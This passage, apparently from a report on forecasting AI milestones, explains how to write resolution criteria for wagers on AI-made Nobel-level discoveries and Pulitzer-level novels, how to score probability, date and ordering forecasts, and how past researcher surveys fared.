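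Although Litt was judging his own bet, he was stricter with himself than the terms required. Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026) quotes a February 2026 statement in which he wrote that he now expected to lose. He conceded in August, days after OpenAI announced results on ten open problems, and said in Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills* that the event "still has not happened" but that he expected it very soon. His concession settled the money, but anyone scoring Besiroglu's prediction should still wait for a good enough paper or for March 2030.

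The wording also did not separate the ability to write one Annals paper from the ability to write any of them. Litt had imagined that a system with the first ability would have the second, but he found that AI's high-quality work covers only "a fairly small sliver" of what mathematicians do. A Nobel wager has the same problem, because one brilliant discovery might be a fluke.

Even the terms of the bet changed in retelling. Besiroglu compared the AI with papers in the Annals and capped the computing cost. In his summary a year later, Litt compared it with "the best few papers published in 2025" and set the cost at that of human experts. The difference caused no dispute, but it might with more than $1,000 at stake.

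### Writing the conditions

Resolution criteria are the written conditions that decide whether a forecast came true. Real-money prediction markets provide the best evidence of how these criteria fail, because traders lose money over details in the wording. Polymarket and Kalshi, the two largest, together settle about 6,000 questions a month, and Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* describes some of the disputes.

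Several disputes began with the definition of the event. Polymarket traders staked over $100 million on whether Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukraine's president, would wear a suit. It was unclear whether the jacket he wore counted as one, and the people who vote on Polymarket's disputes changed sides several times before deciding it didn't. "Nobel-level" is much vaguer than "suit", so a wager should name the eligible fields, the standard of comparison and the number of works required. It also helps to include a few examples that would count and a few that wouldn't. Polymarket defined an invasion of Venezuela as an offensive meant to control territory, then resolved the question as "no" after US forces bombed the country and captured its president. The definition was reasonable, but many traders had evidently understood "invasion" differently.

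How much human help a wager allows can matter more than the event itself. One forecaster, commenting on Astral Codex Ten, gave chances ranging from 80% to 5% for an "ai created song", depending on judging criteria such as whether people could edit the lyrics or choose a few AI-made loops from thousands. It is better to list what people may do than to set a limit such as "90% AI", because nobody can measure 10% of a novel.

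Otherwise, observers will describe the same work differently. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, relayed the news that Alpöge had gotten Anthropic's models to prove the hypothesis. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, put Claude's name first and included a section on how much Alpöge mattered.

A deadline of "by 2029" could mean the start or the end of the year. The creator of *By 2029, will any AI be able to read a novel*, a question on the play-money market Manifold, had to pick one. The terms of a prize wager must also specify whether the deadline applies to the work, its publication or the award. If the wager is on an award, betting should close well before the announcement. Twelve hours before the 2025 Nobel Peace Prize announcement, a Polymarket bet raised the eventual winner's probability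 from 4% to 73%. The trader had apparently found a draft of the announcement on the Nobel website, according to Astral Codex Ten.

The evidence clause should name a source that is hard to alter and say what happens if it changes. Kalshi settled a question about the Oscars audience using the first figure the New York Times published, although the newspaper printed a higher one the next day. Polymarket once relied on a research institute's map of the war in Ukraine, which someone at the institute changed a few hours before the question resolved. Sources can also disappear. One of the bettors in Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* noted the risk that developers would stop reporting results on the tests meant to settle it. Manifold's *Will Terence Tao publish a Math paper* is a better model. It required Tao to acknowledge explicitly, in a published paper,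 that AI had solved a result first, which anyone could check. The question has resolved as "yes".

A wager that official statistics can settle needs no judges. The writer Freddie deBoer offered Alexander a wager on how normal the US economy would be in February 2029, with conditions such as an unemployment rate of no more than 18%. Manifold's *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?* lists the terms. No agency publishes a figure for the quality of novels, so a wager on a book's calibre needs judges. The bettors should at least name them in advance, exclude anyone with a stake in the answer, and plan for replacements if the wager runs for years.

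A wager about which of two events will happen first also needs a rule for ties and for the case where neither happens. Metaculus' *Who will win the bet Gary Marcus vs Nathan Young* (2025), about driverless taxis, includes a third outcome, "Other", which forecasters put at 8%. Bettors can annul the wager in that case and take back their stakes, or they can split the money. The creator of another Manifold question considered settling an unclear case at a percentage, so that if an AI solved the deciding problem half the time, the question would resolve at 50%. This uses more of the available information than annulment does, but the two sides can then dispute the percentage.

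The wager needs a separate clause on hidden authorship, because a prizewinning author may have lied about AI's role in the book. A good clause requires proof of what the AI did, such as complete prompts and drafts, and doesn't accept an AI detector's score. It should also set a date after which new revelations can't change the payout.

### Ways to judge calibre

One reader of the bet's announcement suggested a blind test for the books and screenplays. Judges would sort unfamiliar texts into human and AI, and the AI would pass if they put one of its texts with the award-winning human ones. This tests whether judges can spot a machine, not whether the writing is good, so a dull novel with a few spelling mistakes might pass. A better test would still hide the source but ask judges which book is better.

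Another reader worried about flukes and cherry-picking. Suppose AI writes a novel that 30% of expert readers would prefer to a typical Pulitzer winner. If nine of them vote independently, the novel has a 10% chance of winning a majority. If the AI's developers submit ten such novels, the chance that at least one wins is 65%. With 25 voters, the chance falls to 1.7% for a single novel and 16% for ten. A wager should therefore use a large panel and limit the number of entries.

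| Method | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Blind panel | Reputation can't influence the verdict | Experts may recognize the work, and novels take a long time to read |
| Open vote of experts | Cheap, and suits science | Publicity influences voters, and early votes may misjudge a discovery |
| Lesser prize | Judges and dates already exist | Standards vary, and the judges may ban AI |
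| One named judge | Quick | Depends on that person's honesty and taste |
| AI judge | Almost free | Its taste may differ greatly from that of human experts |

A blind panel suits fiction best, because judges can compare a new novel with an old prizewinner they haven't read. It hardly works for a major scientific discovery, because every specialist will have heard of it. An open vote is more practical for discoveries, ideally several years after publication. The question must also ask for each expert's own verdict, because asking experts to predict how others will vote led to the confusion over the Forecasting Research Institute's 23%.

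Lesser prizes are useful if the bettors choose one in advance. "Any literary award" would be too easy to satisfy, as Shen Yang's second prize shows. Bettors could instead pick a prize whose winners often go on to win the bigger one, such as the Lasker Awards in medicine, which have often gone to future Nobel laureates.

*Hurtling through 2026* gives forecasts a lenient and a strict version and asks two AI models whether each has come true. Two thresholds are a good idea for any wager about calibre, since they show how close a near miss was. AI judges cost almost nothing, but on prose they have differed too much from human readers to replace them.

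### Two model wagers

The wagers below apply the same standards to science and literature. Both use these terms:

- **Calibre:** Each of 25 expert judges compares the work with a randomly chosen winner of the same prize from the past 30 years. It passes if at least 13 think it is as good or better. Judges of novels read both books without names or covers, and neither may be one they already know.
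- **AI-assisted:** The finished work depends on an idea, a result or a passage that AI supplied, and the people credited with the work confirm this in writing.
- **AI-authored:** People may set the subject in up to 200 words, carry out experiments exactly as the AI specifies, and publish the work. They may not suggest a method, a plot or a revision, or choose between drafts.
- **Evidence:** For AI-authored work, the judges receive every prompt, draft and laboratory record. A detector's score doesn't count.
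- **Date:** A work dates from the day its full text becomes public.
- **Entries:** Each side may enter one work per year of publication, up to five years after it appears.
- **Judges:** Both bettors must accept every judge, and no judge may work for an AI company or own shares in one.
- **Later revelations:** New evidence corrects the published result for five years after settlement, but the money stays where it is.
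- **Annulment:** Both bettors take back their stakes if fewer than 21 judges vote.

**The Clark wager:** *Between 20 May 2026 and 30 April 2027, people will make public an AI-assisted discovery of Nobel calibre in physics, chemistry or medicine. The judges vote in April 2032. If such a discovery wins a Nobel before then, the answer is "yes" at once.*

**Its literary twin:** *Between the same dates, a US publisher will bring out an AI-assisted novel of Pulitzer calibre. The judges vote in April 2032. If such a novel wins a Pulitzer before then, the answer is "yes" at once.*

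The window opens on the day of Clark's Oxford lecture, so older discoveries don't count. It is more generous than his wording, which named only April 2027. The wager also uses a vote in place of his open-ended wait for a prize. Waiting until 2037 for the Nobel committees to decide would be closer to what he said, but the award delay means he would probably lose even if he was right about the science.

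**The order wager:** *An AI-authored discovery of Nobel calibre in physics, chemistry or medicine will become public before an AI-authored novel of Pulitzer calibre, and by 31 December 2035. If the two appear within 90 days of each other, or neither appears by the deadline, both bettors take back their stakes.*

This wager is slow to settle. If a novel from 2032 passes, its backer can't collect immediately, because the other side has until 2036 to enter a discovery from 2031. The delay allows time for a discovery's importance to become clear.

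### Three awkward cases

The Riemann proof fails both wagers because mathematics isn't one of the Nobel sciences. If the bettors added mathematics, with a mathematics prize for comparison, the proof would be an excellent candidate for the Clark wager, since it appeared exactly six months after Clark's lecture and Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea. It would still fail the order wager, because Alpöge spent about six weeks guiding the search.

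Under the Marcus–Brundage terms, six weeks of one person's time fits within ten person-weeks, but the judges could reasonably decide either way on whether his involvement was "little". The Clay Mathematics Institute has a similar problem with its $1 million prize. In December 2026 its president, Martin Bridson, said that the prize's rules predate AI and that the institute hadn't decided who should get the money, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Math*.

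Suppose a novel published in March 2027 wins the 2028 Pulitzer, and two years later its publisher finds traces of AI in the drafts, as Boréal did with Orélien's. The author denies that AI wrote any of it. The novel can't win the order wager, because nobody can produce the prompts. It also fails the literary twin, unless the author admits that the book depended on something AI supplied. If AI really wrote most of the book, both results are wrong. A looser evidence rule would avoid that mistake, but it would also let bettors win on suspicion. The strict rule hurts the order wager less than it would an award wager, because backers of the order wager can openly have an AI write a novel and enter that instead.

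The hardest case is a drug. Suppose an AI system proposes a new way to treat Alzheimer's disease, people test it in the laboratory, and their paper appears in March 2027. The discovery falls within Clark's window and clearly counts as AI-assisted. But if the results of the decisive trial in patients don't come out until 2033, the judges will vote a year before that and may well reject a discovery that later wins a Nobel Prize.

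In the order wager, the drug raises a different problem. A technician who follows the AI's instructions doesn't break the limit on human help, but a biologist who notices something odd in a dish and suggests another experiment does. Biologists do this constantly, so few discoveries in biology would qualify unless robots ran the experiments. An AI can write a novel without such help, so anyone backing science should ask for better than even odds.

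## How to score probabilities, dates and orderings

A scoring rule measures a forecast by turning its stated probability and the outcome into a number. A settled bet shows who won the money, but the winner may have been lucky. With some adjustment, the same basic scores can handle milestone forecasts stated as probabilities, dates or orderings.

### Two scores for a yes-or-no forecast

The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

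The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, and scores closer to zero are better. A forecaster who gives an event a 70% probability scores ln 0.7 = −0.36 if it happens and ln 0.3 = −1.20 if it doesn't.

*Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) proposed the squared score for weather forecasts. Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, wanted a score that would not tempt forecasters into "playing the system" by predicting something other than what they believed. His original formula adds the squared gaps for rain and for no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2 and gives double the modern figure for a yes-or-no question. Anyone comparing published Brier scores should check which version was used.

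Both are proper scoring rules, which means forecasters get their best expected score only by stating the probability they believe. Some reasonable-looking scores are not proper. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of a score equal to the probability the forecaster gave to the correct outcome, applied to whether a fair die will show a six. The honest forecast of 17% scores 0.72 on average, but a dishonest 5% scores 0.80. This rule is equivalent to scoring by the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, which *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (2021) lists as improper.

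Squaring the gap fixes the problem, and the proof is short. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is q but states p. The expected Brier score is:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second term on the right doesn't depend on p, and the first is zero only when p equals q. A forecaster who believes 70% therefore expects a score of 0.21 for reporting 70%, 0.25 for reporting 90% and 0.30 for reporting 100%. Because of the second term, even an honest, well-informed forecaster gets a poor score on a question whose probability is close to 50%.

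The two rules differ mainly in how they penalize confident mistakes. The worst possible Brier score is 1, but someone who gives 0% to an event that happens gets a log score of minus infinity. Metaculus avoids infinite scores by limiting forecasts to between 0.1% and 99.9%.

The choice of scoring rule can decide who wins. Suppose nine of ten milestones happen, and one forecaster gave each a 99% chance while another gave each 70%. The first forecaster has the better average Brier score, 0.10 against 0.13, but the worse average log score, −0.47 against −0.44, because the log score penalizes a confident miss more heavily. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) point out in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* that proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently however much data there is. Rivals should therefore agree on a rule before they know the results.

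### Claims without a probability

Suppose a researcher says that AI will make a Nobel-level discovery within 12 months, and it doesn't. The score depends on how confident we assume the researcher was.

| Assumed confidence | Brier if it fails | Log if it fails | Brier if it succeeds | Log if it succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.49 | −1.20 | 0.09 | −0.36 |
| 90% | 0.81 | −2.30 | 0.01 | −0.11 |
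| 99% | 0.98 | −4.61 | 0.0001 | −0.01 |

The claim has no Brier score of its own because the scorer has to supply the probability, and a hostile scorer can double the penalty by choosing 99% instead of 70%. Marking the claim simply as wrong avoids that choice but loses information, because failed forecasts of 51% and 99% would count equally. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) makes the general point that a right-or-wrong score can't distinguish between forecasts on the same side of its threshold.

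If "will" means any probability above 50%, the failed claim scored worse than a 50% forecast, whatever the exact number. But a researcher who says that AI "could" make the discovery within a year may have meant 5%, which would get an excellent score of 0.0025 if the discovery isn't made.

A fair scorer would assume the same confidence for everyone who says "will" and would include the claims that came true. Scores also depend on which questions each person answered. Someone who gave a 1% chance every year to an AI-authored novel winning a Pulitzer would have a nearly perfect record so far without knowing anything about AI or novels. Comparing forecasters on the same questions removes this advantage. A scorer can also compare them with a simple rule, as Brier did. In his example, it rained on three of ten occasions, and the forecasts scored 0.19 on his doubled scale, while saying 30% every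 time would have scored 0.42.

### Scoring a date

A date forecast is a collection of yes-or-no forecasts, one for each possible deadline. Someone who gives a 30% chance of a discovery by the end of 2028 and 50% by the end of 2029 has made two of these forecasts, and a scorer can calculate a Brier score for each and add the scores.

Here are three invented forecasts for a Nobel-level discovery, with scores for two possible outcomes.

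| | Moderate | Optimist | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|
| By end of 2027 | 10% | 60% | 1% |
| By end of 2028 | 30% | 90% | 2% |
| By end of 2029 | 50% | 95% | 3% |
| By end of 2030 | 70% | 97% | 4% |
| By end of 2031 | 90% | 99% | 5% |
| **Score if it happens in 2029** | 0.45 | 1.17 | 2.77 |
| **Score if it hasn't happened by the end of 2031** | 1.65 | 3.99 | 0.01 |

If the discovery comes in 2029, the correct answers are no, no, yes, yes and yes. The moderate's score is 0.1² + 0.3² + 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.45. Nearly all of the optimist's penalty comes from the first two deadlines, and nearly all of the sceptic's comes from the last three.

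With a deadline at every moment instead of every year, the sum becomes the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

F(x) is the stated probability that the event happens by time x, y is the time it happens, and the term in braces is 1 once it has happened and 0 before. Each moment contributes an ordinary Brier score, so forecasters still get their best expected score by stating the probabilities they believe.

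The score is in years, so it is easy to interpret. A forecaster who names a single date and treats it as certain scores the size of their error, so "2031" scores 2 if the discovery comes in 2029. A bare date can be scored only by making the harsh assumption that the forecaster saw no chance of any other date. Forecasters who give a couple of points on the curve, as Amodei did with his 50% and 90%, are easy to score at those deadlines but not between them.

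The CRPS also gives credit for near misses. Metaculus instead scores dates by the logarithm of the probability density at the actual date, so a forecaster who put all their probability on June 2030 scores hardly any better if the event comes in July 2030 than if it comes in 2045.

### Events that haven't happened yet

Most of the dated predictions about AI prizes are still open. A forecast of when an event will happen is censored if the event has not happened by the time of scoring. *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues, 2026), which comes from the statistics of events such as patients' deaths, explains how to score such forecasts. The scorer cuts off both the forecast and the outcome at the scoring date and groups all later dates together as "not yet".

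For the CRPS, this means adding up the scores for the deadlines that have passed and ignoring the rest, as in the last row of the table. For the log score, it means taking the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the event not having happened yet. If the event has not happened by the end of 2031, the moderate gets ln 0.10 = −2.30, the optimist ln 0.01 = −4.61 and the sceptic ln 0.95 = −0.05.

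A censored score doesn't test predictions for years after the cutoff. Two sceptics who gave the same probabilities up to 2031 would get identical scores, even if one expected the discovery in 2060 and the other thought it would never happen.

Leaving out open questions until they resolve favours optimists. The milestones that have resolved by any given date are the ones that came early, so people who predicted early dates look more accurate than they are. Ending the scoring period when an event happens causes a related problem. Metaculus gives the example of whether a new human will land on the Moon before 2030, a question that can only resolve early as "yes". If the site averaged scores only up to the resolution, a forecaster could cheat by predicting nearly 100% at first and lowering the figure later. To prevent this, Metaculus averages over the whole planned period and gives a score of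 zero for each day after an early resolution.

If possible, every question should have the same scoring date. In medical studies, patients drop out at different times, and statisticians correct for this by giving more weight to those who remain. Zobolas, Sonabend and colleagues (2022), in *When Are Scoring Rules Proper?*, proved that the corrected Brier score can stop being proper if some patients never have the event and some never drop out. It then rewards forecasters who understate the chance that the event is still to come. An AI laureate may never exist, so a scorer who followed each forecast for a different, unpredictable length of time could have the same problem. On a fixed date, everyone can see whether the milestone has happened, so no correction is needed.

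### Which of two milestones comes first

A forecast of which milestone comes first needs three outcomes: science first, literature first, and neither by the deadline. Without the third, someone who thinks both milestones are far away can't say so.

The simplest way to turn two dates into an ordering is the constant-rate model, in which a milestone that hasn't happened yet has the same chance of happening each month. Suppose a forecaster's median is 4 years for the discovery and 8 years for the book, and the two are independent. Each rate is ln 2 divided by the median, or about 0.173 a year for the discovery and 0.087 for the book. The discovery's rate is twice the book's, so with no deadline it comes first with probability 0.173/(0.173 + 0.087) = 2/3.

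With a ten-year deadline, the chance that AI hasn't reached the science milestone is 2^(−10/4), or 17.7%, and the chance that it hasn't reached the literature milestone is 2^(−10/8), or 42.0%. Multiplying them gives a 7% chance that it reaches neither. The other 93% splits two to one, which gives a 62% chance that science comes first and a 31% chance that literature does.

The three-way Brier score adds the squared differences between each outcome's forecast probability and its result, which is 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. If science comes first, the score is (0.62 − 1)² + 0.31² + 0.07², or about 0.25.

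| What happens | Stated probability | Three-way Brier | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science first | 62% | 0.25 | −0.48 |
| Literature first | 31% | 0.86 | −1.18 |
| Neither within 10 years | 7% | 1.33 | −2.60 |

These Brier scores are on the original scale from 0 to 2. A forecast that gives each outcome a probability of one third would get a Brier score of 0.67 and a log score of −1.10, whatever happened. Anyone who expects the book first can swap the labels.

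If a bet returns the stakes when neither milestone arrives by the deadline, only the ratio between the first two rows matters. This forecaster should want odds of 2 to 1 whether the deadline is five years away or fifty. The three-way score depends on the deadline because it also measures how well the forecaster predicted whether either milestone would arrive by then.

### When both dates depend on AI progress

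Independence is a poor assumption here, because a stall or acceleration in overall AI progress would probably shift the dates of both milestones in the same direction.

Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be fast, with medians of 2 years for science and 4 for literature, or slow, with medians of 8 and 16. The overall medians are still just under 4 and 8 years. Science is twice as likely as literature to come first in both cases, so with no deadline it still comes first with probability 2/3. But the chance that neither arrives within ten years is 0.6% if progress is fast and 27% if it is slow, which averages to 14%, twice the earlier figure.

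A tighter connection changes the probability of each ordering. If the same advances produce both milestones, and the book always takes exactly twice as long as the discovery, then the discovery is certain to come first, provided either arrives. This is true even though nobody knows how long either will take and the medians are still 4 and 8 years.

The shape of each forecast also affects the chance that science comes first. Under the constant-rate model, a milestone is no more likely next year than this year, which is odd for a technology that keeps improving. If the rates instead rise in proportion to the time elapsed, independent forecasts with medians of 4 years for science and 8 for literature give science an 80% chance of coming first.

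| Model, all with medians of about 4 and 8 years | Science first | Literature first | Neither by year 10 | Brier if science is first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, constant rates | 62% | 31% | 7% | 0.25 |
| Shared fast or slow progress | 57% | 29% | 14% | 0.28 |
| Independent, rising rates | 80% | 20% | Under 1% | 0.08 |
| Book always takes twice as long | 82% | 0% | 18% | 0.06 |

Two medians are therefore not enough to score a forecaster on the ordering. Grace's surveys, for example, gave separate dates for bestsellers and theorems, but a reader can't tell from these how likely respondents thought theorems were to come first. A forecaster who cares about the order should state its probability directly. The last model also shows the risk of false certainty, because a single early novel would give it a log score of minus infinity.

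### Ranking many milestones

For a longer list, a rank correlation measures how closely the predicted order matches the real one. Kendall's tau is the easiest to calculate. It is the number of milestone pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a completely reversed one scores −1.

Suppose someone predicts that AI will produce a hit song, a bestseller, a famous theorem, a Pulitzer-level novel and a Nobel-level drug, in that order. The actual order is theorem, song, bestseller, drug, novel. Five milestones make ten pairs. The forecaster wrongly put the song and the bestseller before the theorem, and the novel before the drug, so three pairs are wrong and seven are right. Tau is (7 − 3)/10 = 0.4.

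A random ranking of five milestones puts at least seven of the ten pairs in the right order 24% of the time, so a score of seven is weak evidence of skill. The pairs also aren't independent, since one misjudged milestone can put every pair it belongs to in the wrong order.

Tau also doesn't account for confidence or timing. A pair of milestones predicted in the wrong order lowers tau by the same amount whether they arrive a week or 20 years apart. If only one of a pair has happened, the scorer knows which came first, but if neither has, the pair can't be scored yet. Dropping such pairs is safer than guessing their order, but the score then covers only part of the forecast and may change later.

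For a serious contest, it is better to ask each forecaster for the probability that, by a deadline, the first milestone in each pair will have happened before the second. The scorer can then use the Brier or log score as before. This takes more work, because a list of ten milestones has 45 pairs.

### How little one result proves

Suppose one forecaster gave an 80% chance to what happened and another gave it 40%. The result favours the first forecaster by only 2 to 1, because the first thought it twice as likely. A reader who began with no opinion about which of them understood AI better should now be 67% confident in the first. If the reader had instead begun by trusting the second forecaster four times as much as the first, they should still trust the second twice as much.

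The log score measures this directly. The difference between ln 0.8 and ln 0.4 is ln 2, or about 0.69. Metaculus rescales its log score so that a 50% forecast earns zero and a perfect forecast earns 100 points. The two forecasters therefore get +68 and −32, and the 100-point gap corresponds to one doubling of the probability.

The order of the two prizes would be similarly weak evidence, even between forecasters with opposite views. Suppose a rival to the constant-rate forecaster above reverses the medians, to 8 years for science and 4 for literature. If science comes first within the decade, the constant-rate forecaster gave that outcome 62% and the rival gave it 31%, so the evidence is again only 2 to 1.

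Evidence accumulates over many questions. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) explains that if the events are independent, the sum of a forecaster's log scores is the logarithm of the probability they assigned to the whole set of outcomes. Suppose one forecaster says 80% on every question, another says 40%, and the first is right about the probabilities. Each event that happens doubles the odds in favour of the first forecaster, and each one that doesn't divides them by three. Starting from even odds, it takes about nine questions on average to reach 20 to 1.

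AI milestones are rarely independent, so the real number is higher. Someone who expected rapid progress in mathematics would have done well on the unit distance conjecture, the matrix exponent and the Riemann hypothesis. But all three successes came from the same generation of models, so they provide less evidence than three separate tests would.

Checking calibration, or how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen, takes even more forecasts. If a perfectly calibrated person makes 20 independent predictions at 80%, usually between 13 and 19 will come true. In Brier's set of 85 rain forecasts, it rained only about half the time when the forecasters had said 80% or more, which is a clear sign of overconfidence if enough of the 85 were in that group. Hardly any AI researcher has published even 20 milestone forecasts with probabilities, so most claims that a particular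 person is well or badly calibrated on AI rest on very little evidence.

### How bets and markets compare

A forecast can be scored without an opponent, and the score depends on the exact probability. A bet at fixed stakes shows only whether each person's probability is above or below the one implied by the odds. Brundage's side of his bet with Marcus pays the same whether he was 92% or 99% confident, but those two forecasts would get very different scores.

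One style of betting reproduces the log score. Suppose two people each have $100 and can bet at even odds, and both divide all their money between "yes" and "no" in proportion to their beliefs. The one who believes 80% puts $80 on "yes" and has $160 if it happens. The one who believes 40% ends up with $80. The 2 to 1 ratio of their money equals the strength of the evidence for the first forecast over the second. If they keep betting this way, the person with the better total log score ends up richer. Few people would risk everything they own, so real winnings depend on how much people stake as well as how well they forecast.

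Some prediction markets have a scoring rule built in. *Strategy-Proof Incentives for Predictions* (2018) describes a design by the economist Robin Hanson as the usual standard. In this design, a trader moves the market's probability and receives the new forecast's score minus the old one's. With a log score worth $100 a point, a trader who moves the probability from 40% to 80% gains $69 if the event happens and loses $110 if it doesn't. A trader who believes the probability is 80% expects to make about $33 from this move.

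This makes honesty the best policy for a trader who acts once, but one who can return later may do better by keeping quiet or misleading people. For example, an employee of an AI company who knows about an unannounced discovery might first push the probability down, persuade others to follow, and then make more money by pushing it back up.

### Why distant prices mislead

Market prices are a less reliable guide to distant events, because traders' money is tied up until the question settles. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) gives the example of a trader who can pay 50 cents for a contract she thinks has a 60% chance of paying $1. She expects to make 10 cents whether the market settles tomorrow or in five years. Over five years, 50 cents in a bond paying 4% would earn almost 11 cents with far less risk, so she has no reason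 to correct the price.

In economic theory, this should push distant prices towards 50%. If a contract on an AI laureate by 2045 trades at 10 cents, someone who thinks the true chance is 2% has to lock up 90 cents for an expected profit of 8 cents. A buyer who thinks the chance is 18% expects the same profit from locking up only 10 cents. The buyer is much more likely to find the trade worthwhile, so the price stays too high.

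The size of the effect is uncertain. An earlier study of real markets found distortions of about 5 to 11 percentage points. Maresca simulated markets with AI traders and found that lengthening the horizon from four days to two years added only 0.72 points. Paying interest on the traders' positions removed about 83% of the loss in accuracy. But AI traders may be more rational than people, and two years is short compared with the horizons of many AI Nobel forecasts.

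In *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, Gebele and Matthes (2026) measured the cost of waiting for payouts on Polymarket. For months, traders could buy a contract for about 96 cents that would pay $1 if Jesus Christ did not return in 2025. They wanted the 4-cent discount as compensation for locking up their money, so the price didn't imply that they saw a 4% chance of the Second Coming. Across many near-certain contracts, this compensation came to roughly 3% to 7% a year, depending on the estimation method.

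For contracts more than 180 days from settlement, correcting prices for this discount reduced the calibration error by 20% but the Brier score by only 0.6%. Most of the Brier score came from uncertainty about the events themselves, the q(1 − q) term in the earlier proof, which no adjustment can remove.

A trader who wants a 5% annual return would discount a dollar guaranteed in 25 years to about 30 cents. But the buyers of "yes" and "no" together have to put up the full dollar, so unless the market pays interest, they lose 25 years of returns on it. A real-money market on whether an AI will win a Nobel by 2050 would therefore attract mostly people who enjoy betting or care about the subject.

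### Rewarding forecasts that take decades to check

Scores don't tie up any money, but a distant score is a weak incentive too. Metaculus has scheduled its question about an AI laureate to resolve in 2200, when none of today's forecasters will be alive. A proper scoring rule also doesn't guarantee that people make an effort. Astral Codex Ten relays a complaint that under an earlier Metaculus system, forecasters could earn points on many questions however wrong they were, which rewarded them for answering everything. Metaculus replaced that system in late 2023.

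One solution is to score people against each other's forecasts while they wait for the outcome. In reciprocal scoring, forecasters are rewarded for accurately predicting the median forecast of another group. The hope is that both groups will try to work out the truth, because it is the most obvious thing for them to agree on. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) tested this on questions whose answers could be checked. Forecasters scored this way were as accurate as those scored against real outcomes, and both were more accurate than a control group.

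That result is encouraging, but Lehmann (2024) points out in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* that the 1,284 participants were trying to match a separate team of superforecasters. They could reasonably assume that the team would be close to the truth. Two ordinary groups predicting each other might do worse. Lehmann reviewed more than 25 such methods and concluded that the evidence was too weak to recommend any yet, partly because most are so complicated that participants can't see why honesty is in their interest.

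Rewarding agreement can also discourage people from using what only they know. In Lehmann's example, two players earn points for giving a picture the same label. A player who recognizes an Iberian lynx should still write "lynx", because the other player probably won't know the species. A chemist who alone understands why an AI's discovery matters would have the same reason to give the conventional forecast.

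A simpler option is a lottery, in which only some forecasts are checked. Lehmann notes that a proper scoring rule still rewards honesty if there is only some chance that anyone will check the answer. A sponsor could ask for the probability that each of 50 AI-written novels will pass a blind panel, then pay for panels on five chosen at random. Forecasters would have to take all 50 seriously. This assumes they care only about their average winnings, since people who dislike risk may move their forecasts towards 50% to avoid a very bad score.

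For dates, a sponsor doesn't have to wait for the event. Because the CRPS is a sum over deadlines, the sponsor can pay for each year's forecast when that year ends. Someone who gave a 25% chance of an AI laureate by the end of 2029 would receive a score of 0.06 that December if there was none, or 0.56 if there was one, even if the full question stayed open until 2200. The same method works for the order of the two prizes if forecasters give the three probabilities for a series of deadlines, such as 2028, 2030 and 2035. These payments don't test what people believe about 2100, but they give forecasters a reason to be careful about the years they will live to see.

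## How earlier forecasts of AI milestones have fared

By December 2026 AI had reached milestones in mathematics that forecasters had placed decades away, but nobody had confirmed that it had written a bestseller or a Top 40 hit. Whether many past forecasts were right depends on how strictly the scorer reads the milestone, so this section gives the criterion for each forecast.

### Mathematics and bestsellers in the researcher surveys

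Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* lists the median dates that AI researchers gave for 32 milestones in Grace's 2016 and 2022 surveys. Four of the milestones concern mathematics or creative work.

| Milestone | 2016 median | 2022 median | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the top competitors in the Putnam | 2051 | 2027 | Met by November 2025 |
| Prove theorems as hard as those in top journals | 2066 | 2037 | Met in May 2026, on a lenient reading |
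| Compose a song good enough for the US Top 40 | 2026 | 2029 | Not established |
| Write a New York Times bestseller | 2046 | 2032 | Not established |

Alexander's 2016 dates differ from those in Grace's paper by up to seven years, which is too little to change any verdict here.

The Putnam is a yearly mathematics contest for North American undergraduates. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 problems, on which the best human score was 90. The median forecast from 2016 was therefore about 26 years too late, and the one from 2022 was less than two years too late.

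Whether AI has reached the research mathematics milestone depends on how the milestone is defined. If AI only had to prove something as hard as the theorems in top journals, it did so when OpenAI's model disproved the unit distance conjecture, 40 years before the median forecast in the 2016 survey and 11 years before the median in the 2022 survey. But the 2016 survey's full wording required a system to come up with the theorems itself and to prove them routinely, which AI has not yet done. AI also solved several long-unsolved problems in 2026, which respondents to the 2023 survey had not expected until 2050.

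The bestseller milestone is an AI-written novel or short story good enough for the New York Times list. The mostly machine-written works known to have won prizes were in Slovak, Chinese and Japanese, so they are little help in judging whether AI has reached it. An undisclosed AI novel could already have made the list, since authors like Coral Hart publish hundreds of them under pen names.

If no such novel or song has met its milestone unnoticed, the 2016 survey got the order badly wrong. It predicted the song first, then the bestseller, the Putnam and the theorems. Five of the six pairs now have a known order (on the lenient reading of the theorems), and the survey got only one right, the Putnam before the theorems. Kendall's tau for those five pairs is −0.6. The 2022 survey moved the Putnam to first place and scores 0.2.

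### AI songs on the Billboard charts

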